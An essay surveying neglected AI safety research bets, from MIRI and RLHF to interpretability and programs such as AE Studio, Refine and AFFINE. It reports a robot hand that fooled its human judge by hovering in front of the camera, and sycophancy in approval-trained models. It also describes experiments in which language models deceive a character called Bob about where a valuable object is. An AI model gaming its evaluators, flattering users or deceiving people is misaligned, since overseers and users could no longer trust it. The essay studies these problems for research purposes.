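Many machine-learning researchers thought MIRI's work was too remote from real AI. Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers were mostly unimpressed in 2016, and the funder gave MIRI $500,000, less than it might have. A year later it gave $3.75 million over three years, in part because a respected machine-learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favorably. One informed reader had greatly changed the funder's estimate, which suggests that the earlier consensus rested on little evidence.

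In 2022 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, reviewed his colleagues' research plans to see whether each addressed what he calls the sharp left turn. In a sharp left turn, an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while the training that made it behave well stops working. He compares this to people inventing birth control even though evolution shaped them to have children. He concluded that the larger field was "basically not working on this particular hard problem".

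Soares found a gap by reasoning from the problem, so anyone who doubts the sharp left turn, as some of his colleagues did, has no reason to see one. He admitted that he was answering imaginary versions of his colleagues and had probably misunderstood some of their plans. He also praised John Wentworth for attacking the real problem, though he guessed that Wentworth's approach was wrong.

By then MIRI had reported that a newer, mostly secret line of research had gone worse than hoped. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and communication first, because it thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. Yudkowsky and Soares published a book in 2025 calling for a worldwide halt to superhuman AI development. Benson-Tilsen, who blames deference to Yudkowsky for the late start, wishes people had tried this kind of persuasion earlier.

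The mathematical program was MIRI's main work for about a decade, and its backers abandoned it without anyone showing that it was mistaken. An observer in 2014 could have seen that neural networks were advancing quickly and that the mathematics had no obvious finishing date.

### Learning from human preferences

A programmer can tell an AI to maximize the score in a video game, but can't easily write a formula for a graceful backflip or a helpful answer. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems on people's judgments instead. A person watched two short clips of the AI's behavior and chose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score r that predicted these choices, using this formula:

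chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model scores clip A one point higher than clip B, it predicts that people will prefer A about 73 percent of the time. The AI then practiced getting high scores from the reward model, and people compared more clips as the AI improved. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

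Christiano and his colleagues began with the problem that people can't write down much of what they want. They also noted that other researchers had trained AI on human judgments, but not at a scale that suited modern neural networks. It isn't clear from the surviving papers which consideration came first. The idea faced less hostility than the others here. Two well-funded companies were happy to pay for this specialty, and most machine-learning researchers were busy with other things.

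OpenAI applied the method to language models, and in early 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT followed that November. Within about five years of the paper, the method had become a standard part of building chatbots.

The bet's effect on the world's safety is less clear. The method made language models much more useful, so it probably helped start the commercial race that many safety researchers fear. Christiano has defended the work, arguing that researchers needed to get basic methods working before they could make progress on harder alignment problems. Models trained on people's approval also learn to flatter. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it made the model agree with users too readily.

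Observers could have predicted that weakness from one of the 2017 experiments, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to hover between the object and the camera, so that it looked to the person judging it as though it was holding the object. The method taught AI to satisfy the judge, so it was limited by what the judge could see.

### Mechanistic interpretability

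Chris Olah started studying the inner workings of neural networks at Google in the mid-2010s, and later led teams doing this at OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2020 he and his colleagues proposed studying networks as biologists study cells under a microscope. In a network that recognizes images, they found units that responded to wheels, windows and car bodies, and traced how these combined into a unit that responded to cars. Many researchers regarded networks as black boxes and doubted that a few neat examples would explain how a whole network behaves.

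Olah reasoned from the networks themselves and hoped that people could eventually inspect an AI for dangerous behavior. He has also encouraged others to work on the subject by pointing out how few people did. These motives are hard to separate from plain curiosity. AI companies paid for most of the early work.

The subject then quickly became fashionable. In 2024 Anthropic found millions of recognizable concepts inside one of its commercial models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified that concept, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every conversation. That year Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked that students needed advisers, funders needed people to fund, and "there is free pizza." Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm "misguided" and blamed it on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated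 grantmakers.

A researcher who joined Olah in 2018 was making an unusual bet, but by 2024 many others were doing similar work. People who choose a subject because others neglect it therefore need to check every year or two whether it is still neglected.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's team reported that sparse coding was worse at detecting users' harmful requests than a much simpler method, a basic classifier trained directly on the network's internal activity. Nine months later the team announced that it was turning away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

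Soares had explained in 2022 why the ambitious version of interpretability might not be enough. The tools would have to keep working on difficult concepts in an AI that had suddenly become far more capable, the AI's design would have to let people aim it at a goal of their choice, and people would have to understand it deeply enough to do so. He doubted all three and thought most researchers were working on easier problems, but he still wanted humanity to put more effort into interpretability. Newcomers who read this before the field became crowded would have had reason to expect modest benefits without dismissing the subject as worthless.

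Mechanistic interpretability still had many researchers after the retreat, and in 2026 Pivotal was still offering fellows a mentor in it. But one of the strongest teams working on the field's best-known goal, reverse-engineering, had stopped pursuing it. Whether reverse-engineering could soon be neglected depends on how many other teams follow, and a count of published papers will show that only after a delay.

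### Who began with the problem

Rosenblatt, Hinton, Karikó and Yudkowsky all seem to have started from something they wanted to understand or fix. Nothing in the usual accounts suggests that they searched their fields for gaps in existing research. Lenat and the 2017 paper "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" each described both a problem and a gap. Funders, such as Open Philanthropy when it took up AI risk, were the clearest examples of people looking for gaps.

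These cases don't show that the first-principles strategy finds better ideas. People usually describe their motives after they know how things turned out, and a story about conviction makes a better memoir than one about looking for an uncrowded topic. Much of what people know about Karikó's early years comes from her autobiography. Researchers who choose ideas because they are neglected may also be harder to notice. Someone who reads that nobody has tried an idea, tries it and gets a useful result may never mention why they chose it.

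In several of these cases, the consensus began with a sound objection but persisted after it was resolved. Backpropagation resolved one such objection in 1986 and modified mRNA resolved another in 2005, but most experts took years to respond. Even without an original idea, a person modeling the consensus could usefully write down why experts reject an approach and check from time to time whether each reason still holds.

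### Counting the bets that failed

People tell Karikó's story because she was right, and hardly anyone writes about a biochemist who spent thirty years on a molecule that never worked. Drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted long enough for anyone to notice is survivorship bias. A historian who knows of 20 neglected ideas that succeeded can't tell from those stories whether people pursued 40 such ideas (a 50 percent success rate) or 4,000 (0.5 percent).

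The bias also distorts advice about what successful people have in common. Karikó persisted for decades despite rejection, but so did Lenat. If nine in ten people whose neglected ideas succeed are stubborn, and so are nine in ten of those whose ideas fail, then stubbornness doesn't help predict who will succeed.

Hinton's other ideas are a better guide to his hit rate than his most famous success. He helped invent Boltzmann machines in the 1980s and promoted capsule networks, a different way of recognizing objects, in 2017. Neither became a standard way to build AI. A donor who trusted his taste would have needed to fund several of his projects and wait a long time for a major success.

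To measure a success rate properly, researchers have to choose which cases to count before they know the results. Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Evangelia Ntzani and John Ioannidis did something close to this for medicine in 2003. They found 101 papers, published in leading science journals between 1979 and 1983, that clearly promised a new treatment or way of preventing disease. Then they looked up what had come of those promises by October 2002.

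| Stage reached about twenty years later | Number of the 101 |
|---|---|
| At least one published randomized trial | 27 |
| At least one trial with a favorable result | 19 |
| License for use in patients | 5 |
| Extensive use for the licensed purpose | 1 |

The figures show how seldom promising ideas lead to widely used treatments, even with the publicity of leading journals. They don't give the success rate of ideas that experts dismissed, because the ideas published in those journals weren't neglected.

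Twenty years may also be too short to judge a bet. Researchers showed in 1990 that mice could make protein from injected mRNA, and a similar count in 2010 would have put mRNA among the failures. Companies tried and failed to make HIV vaccines from fragments of viral protein and from modified viruses, but both technologies later became the basis of COVID-19 vaccines. Whether they count as failures therefore depends on the disease and the year. Other bets may have failed only because the money ran out, in which case the failure is weak evidence against the idea.

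No one appears to have made such a count for neglected ideas in AI safety. The four cases here can't replace one, because people remember them for their influence. Arb Research's 2025 catalogue of about 70 agendas would be a reasonable place to start. Someone could define success now, return to every agenda in 2030, including the forgotten ones, and record which had changed how anyone builds or controls AI.

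## Programs that set out to find overlooked ideas

A few organizations have tried to find AI safety ideas that the field had missed, or to train people who might come up with them. AE Studio started from gaps it saw in the field. Two training programs, Refine and AFFINE, encouraged newcomers to think about the problem without adopting an existing agenda. The PIBBSS fellowship brings in researchers from other disciplines.

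### AE Studio's ten ideas

AE Studio began in 2016 with a plan to earn money as a software consultancy, put the profits into brain–computer interfaces, and eventually use the interfaces to make people intelligent enough to solve problems such as alignment. As AI advanced faster than the company had expected, it set up an alignment team, and in December 2023 it published its "neglected approaches" agenda.

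AE Studio argued that the field's popular agendas might be local maxima, meaning that small changes would only make them worse, even though a very different approach could work better. It thought researchers had explored only a small part of the possible approaches to alignment, so it wanted to try many others.

A footnote turns this into a simple probability model. Suppose m approaches remain unexplored, each has some small chance p of being crucial, and these chances are independent. Then

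chance that at least one is crucial = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ)

If 100 unexplored approaches each have an independent 1 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 63 percent. With 1,000 approaches, it is more than 99 percent.

AE Studio chose the 1 percent only as an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If each approach has a 0.1 percent chance of being crucial, the chance that at least one of 100 is crucial falls below 10 percent. The calculation also covers only whether a crucial approach exists, and finding one is harder. Even at 1 percent each, a company that explores ten approaches has only about a 10 percent chance of including a crucial one, and would still have to recognize it.

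AE Studio was considering analyzing a large collection of alignment writing to find gaps, which would have been a direct form of consensus-modeling. But its ten ideas owed a lot to skills it already had, and half of them involved brains:

- modeling AI on the processes behind human empathy and cooperation
- using advanced AI to develop better brain–computer interfaces, then using those to enhance alignment researchers
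- mapping human values from brain activity
- training AI on brain signals
- bringing neuroscientists together with interpretability researchers

AE Studio also wanted to develop AI designs that could be proven safe, an idea it considered the least neglected on the list. The other four ideas were recruiting people from overlooked disciplines, starting safety businesses, lending engineers to alignment researchers who had more ideas than time, and lobbying governments to fund alignment research.

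AE Studio guessed that people had neglected the work on empathy partly because they confused learning from the brain with assuming that advanced AI would resemble a brain. It also thought that a community trained mostly in mathematics and computer science might not follow cognitive science. AE Studio could have asked some of these people whether they had rejected the idea out of confusion or overlooked it because they didn't know the research.

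In a later account of its history, AE Studio says it turned to alignment because brain–computer interfaces seemed unlikely to develop fast enough to help. If they are too slow, the three ideas that depend on them will all fail, so the list contained closer to eight independent ideas than ten. In the same account, AE Studio doesn't mention any work on provably safe designs or on a startup competition that the agenda had promised. It put more effort into empathy, engineering for other researchers, and policy.

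### Training a model to treat others like itself

AE Studio's best-known method, self-other overlap, came from the work on empathy. Some neuroscientists think people empathize partly because their brains respond similarly to their own experiences and other people's. Unusually altruistic people show more of this overlap, and people with psychopathic traits show less when they see others in pain.

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried to produce something similar in language models. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they were about. In one prompt, the model wants to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob wants to steal it, and the model has to suggest a room to Bob.

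They ran the model on both prompts and recorded the activity in one of its layers, which is a long list of numbers. They then calculated the average squared difference between the two lists:

loss = [(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a_d − b_d)²] / d

Here the a's are the numbers for the prompt about the model, the b's are those for the prompt about Bob, and d is the length of each list. For the lists (1, 3) and (2, 1), the loss would be (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5. The researchers adjusted the model's weights to reduce the loss, and repeated this with many objects. They hoped that a model that processed the two cases alike would also be honest with Bob, because a model has no reason to lie to itself.

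In the test, the model and Bob are in a house and both want an expensive object, such as an espresso machine. Only the model knows which room the object is in. Bob asks, and the model deceives him if it points to the other room, which holds something cheap. The researchers used different rooms and objects from those in training. They trained each model five times and averaged the results. The table also gives scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a general test of chatbot quality.

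| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 17.3% | 7.26 | 7.30 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 9.4% | 8.81 | 8.40 |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 2.7% | 8.96 | 8.50 |

Deception fell sharply, whereas simply asking the models to be honest with Bob had made almost no difference. The two larger models lost a little general ability. All fifteen training runs took about 65 minutes on one graphics processor.

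The method transferred unevenly to new situations. In a story about a treasure hunt, the two larger models completely stopped deceiving Bob, but Mistral still deceived him 99.7 percent of the time. In a story about escaping a locked room, Mistral's rate fell from 98.8 to 59.2 percent, and the larger models' rates fell below 7 percent.

The evidence that overlap caused the improvement is mixed. In Gemma, the researchers' main measure of overlap across the whole network didn't change, although deception fell by 90 points. They then measured a different set of layers and found more overlap there. Those may be the right layers to measure, but the result is weaker evidence because the researchers chose them after the first measure showed no change.

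The models might also have learned something simpler, such as always naming the room with the valuable object, which was the honest answer throughout the main test. In one odd sample answer that Carauleanu and colleagues published, the trained model directs Bob to the right room, then adds that the plastic fork in the other room is a decoy meant to mislead people, which nothing in the story suggests. It would be useful to compare these models with one given ordinary training on honest answers, because if that model did just as well, the overlap would be unnecessary.

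Details of the setup also seem to matter. According to the abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* on the NeurIPS website, deception in the same Mistral model fell from 95.2 to 15.9 percent. That starting rate is more than 20 points higher than in the longer version.

Critics on LessWrong objected that a useful assistant has to distinguish its user from itself, since someone who asks an AI for a sandwich doesn't want the AI to make one for itself. One critic thought this problem invalidated the whole proposal. The researchers had tested for it by asking the models where Bob believed an object was. Two models still answered perfectly, while the accuracy of CalmeRys, which had become the most honest, fell from 100 to 95 percent. That loss is small, but the question was easy.

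Another critic argued that an AI that can reflect on itself would realize that it differs from people, and might then undo the training. A supporter replied that the method at least changes how a model thinks, whereas rewarding good behavior may only teach a deceptive model to behave well when watched. Carauleanu and colleagues left for later the most relevant experiment, which was to try the method on a model that conceals its intentions over a long period.

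Nobody outside AE Studio appears to have published a replication. The models are small and weak by 2026 standards, and the training takes about an hour, so a newcomer could replicate the work as a first project.

### AE Studio's later work

AE Studio also studied whether AI might be conscious, which was not one of its ten ideas. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), by its researchers Cameron Berg, Diogo de Lucena and Judd Rosenblatt, describes an experiment in which they prompted Llama 3.3 70B to attend to its own processing. When they suppressed internal features associated with deception and role-play, the model nearly always claimed to have conscious experience. When they amplified those features, it mostly denied it. This is surprising because one might expect a model that claims to be conscious to be playing a role. But a model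 can make the claim without deception or role-play and still be repeating what people write about themselves.

Its most widely recognized result came from lending engineers to other people's research. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) worked with Anthropic on a way to separate dangerous knowledge from the rest of a language model. They added a small module for each sensitive subject, such as virology. When the model trained on virology papers, they mainly updated the virology module and often froze everything else. A company could then remove the module for ordinary users and keep it for a trusted laboratory.

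With a module removed, the model did about as badly on that module's subject as a model that had never seen the papers. One training run produced five versions of the model that would otherwise have needed five runs. The method worked on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and held up when the researchers tried to restore the removed knowledge by training on dangerous data. It also worked better than filtering the data when half of the documents had no labels.

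The machine-learning conference ICML chose *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* as a spotlight paper, but Anthropic has not used the method in its products and isn't sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues built on several earlier methods, and another group was developing a similar method at the same time. The project is therefore better evidence that lending engineers to researchers is useful than that AE Studio can spot ideas nobody else is working on.

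As of late 2026, AE Studio still describes its strategy as taking "many shots on goal". It also works with officials in Congress, the White House and defense agencies. After three years, it has one original method that nobody else has confirmed and one well-received method that others helped invent. That is a respectable record for a team of about 15, but nobody can say whether the same people would have achieved more if they had worked on a popular agenda.

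### Refine

In 2022 Adam Shimi, a researcher at the London AI safety company Conjecture, started a program to train new researchers rather than produce papers. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argues that no existing approach seemed likely to solve alignment fully, so the field needed people with very different approaches. Shimi thought other programs made this harder. Newcomers who work under an established researcher absorb that person's assumptions along with the useful knowledge, and those who work alone get almost no feedback.

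In Refine, Shimi gave participants feedback as a general mentor and had no agenda for them to join. He looked first for people who were "relentlessly resourceful", then for people with unusual ideas, and last for people who understood alignment. He chose five participants, four from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment independently, and one was fairly new to it.

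The program paid participants' expenses and a stipend for three months, from August to October 2022. They spent the first two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how people could come to know anything about alignment. Over the next ten weeks, each participant proposed an idea, discussed its assumptions and flaws with Shimi, and then developed it or wrote up why they were dropping it.

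In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi scored the program's result as zero out of five. He reported that two of the five participants were pursuing their own research bets, but neither bet was radically different from existing work. Another was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one needed to learn more before starting. The five had published about 25 posts, and all of them said they would highly recommend the program.

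He thought he could have run the program better. He had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites, so most applicants had similar backgrounds, and he was never going to get a linguist or a sociologist. Most participants scored well on the traits that independent research requires, such as tolerance for its financial and emotional strain, but each needed to improve on at least one. He wished he had begun with a broad survey of the field and exercises in finding holes in its models of alignment, because running the program had convinced him that people trying to get free of the field's assumptions should study them earlier and more thoroughly.

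But Shimi ended Refine mainly because he had come to doubt its goal. Training people to find new approaches left the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to somebody else. He had his own ideas about that question and thought he was worse at running programs than most people who ran them. MATS and other programs had also grown since he planned Refine.

Another researcher who had talked to Shimi about Refine thought Shimi had judged it too harshly. This researcher argued that even a perfectly run program would rarely produce a completely new direction, and that its most common success would be a variation on an existing approach. Someone else suggested asking established researchers whether participants were on their way to promising new directions. Both thought three months was clearly too short.

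Arithmetic supports part of this reply. If each participant had a 20 percent chance of producing a radically new agenda, which would be an extraordinary success rate, all five would fail about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Refine's result is therefore weak evidence about whether the method works. But Shimi deserves credit for holding the program to the goal he had announced, because if variations on existing approaches count as success, Refine was trying to do what MATS was already doing with many more people.

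Refine's score also depends on when one counts. In October 2023, *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) introduced a research organization that studies how structure forms inside neural networks as they learn. It uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that few people in AI safety had worked on. Gietelink Oldenziel had taken part in Refine, so one could generously raise the program's score to one out of five. But MATS lists Timaeus and its research agenda among the achievements of its own alumnus Jesse Hoogland. Both programs may have helped, or the founders might have done the same thing without either.

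### PIBBSS and the search for other disciplines

PIBBSS stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. Its organizers expect researchers who study intelligence in animals, brains or societies to know things that would help with AI. They rely on a simple model of the field, in which most members come from a few technical subjects.

When planning Refine, Shimi noted that PIBBSS aimed for diversity without necessarily expecting fellows to start new agendas, and he thought its fellows would be good candidates for later rounds of Refine. He later wrote that PIBBSS had brought together a more varied group than he had, but had trouble with the disciplines furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences. The field is least likely to know the ideas from those disciplines already. After ending Refine, he thought PIBBSS had a reasonable chance of reaching the kinds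 of people he had missed.

Assembling a varied group is only a first step toward finding overlooked ideas. Novel work is often slow to get noticed, so a sociologist's idea may take years to influence AI safety, and someone who counts papers at the end of a fellowship would probably miss that influence.

### AFFINE

The newest of these programs, AFFINE, brought thirty people together for a month in 2026 to study the alignment of superintelligent AI. Its organizers think the field still lacks the concepts to state its central problems properly. Most fellowships call for a finished project within a few months, which a newcomer can produce only by accepting someone else's version of the problem. The organizers also argue that AI is quickly getting better at well-defined technical questions, so people should learn to find the right questions to ask. This argument assumes AI will remain worse than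 people at finding them, which may not be true for long.

The organizers told participants that nobody would judge them on what they produced, but the participants didn't believe it and tried to work out what the organizers secretly wanted. The program wanted people to think for themselves, yet participants stopped guessing only when the organizers eventually stated the goal, which was broad theoretical work and nothing experimental or achievable within a month. That goal ruled out most of what the field does.

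Nineteen mentors gave talks and advice, among them Richard Ngo, Jan Kulveit and Linda Linsefors, who had taken part in Refine. But participants learned mostly from each other. They used an app to list topics they could explain, and others booked sessions with them. This reduces dependence on any one mentor, although thirty people who teach each other for a month may come to share mistakes.

A month later, participants rated their likelihood of recommending AFFINE at 9.1 out of 10 and its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6. Those who planned to work on governance said it had been much more useful than events about governance. The organizers admit they can't measure how freely people were thinking, which is what they care about most. The ratings can't substitute for that measurement, because Refine's participants were just as enthusiastic about their program, which its founder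 scored at zero.

AFFINE's organizers hope to run another seminar as early as the end of 2026, along with a fellowship for people who want to think about the problem for longer. The fellowship would be a better test, because one month is too short for the kind of work the organizers want.

### Looking for gaps and training people to think

Each of these programs combines the two strategies. AE Studio identified gaps in the field, but filled them with ideas from its own experience with brains and software. Shimi started with a judgment about the consensus, that the field had too few approaches, and responded by training people to reason from the problem.

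AE Studio has the more visible results, partly because it could test a specific idea in an afternoon and publish what happened. It also paid its researchers from consulting profits and grants. Graduates of a training program have to find someone to support them, which is harder with a new agenda. The MATS report *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* found a preference for work on a few existing directions over "a profusion of speculative new agendas". A critic replied that anyone who thinks the field is heading the wrong way shouldn't design a program around what the field's current teams want. Both can be right, and if they are, a program like Refine needs to offer its graduates a year or two of funding as well as three months of advice.

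Only a handful of programs have set out to find overlooked ideas, even counting the Alignment Project, for which UK AISI recruited specialists in areas it thought the field underrated. The programs differ in length, size and purpose, and none had a control group, such as similar applicants who were rejected or another team given the same budget to work on a popular agenda.

### What a fair test would require

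A training program with more good applicants than places could measure its effect by admitting some of them by lottery and following everyone. If 2 percent of applicants would develop a valuable new agenda without the program and 10 percent would with it, researchers would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Admitting 140 people would mean running 28 programs the size of Refine.

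A smaller program could measure research proposals, which are more common than new agendas. Everyone in the lottery could write a short proposal before the program and another a year after it. Experienced researchers, along with some from other disciplines, could rate the proposals for quality and originality without knowing who had attended. Their ratings might be wrong, and some might mark down the most unusual ideas, so the organizers should also check after several years whether anyone else had built on the work.

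A search for neglected ideas needs a different test. Before starting, the team could list its ideas, say why it thinks each is neglected, and decide what result would make it stop. It could also ask a few experienced researchers to suggest popular projects that would cost the same as its own, and fund some of them for comparison. People outside the team would then try to reproduce any positive results.

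Such a team should get credit for ideas it drops if it publishes the reasons. If AE Studio had spent two weeks on each of its ten ideas and shown convincingly that eight would fail, it would have saved other people from trying them. Anyone who later counted papers on those subjects would also know why there were so few.
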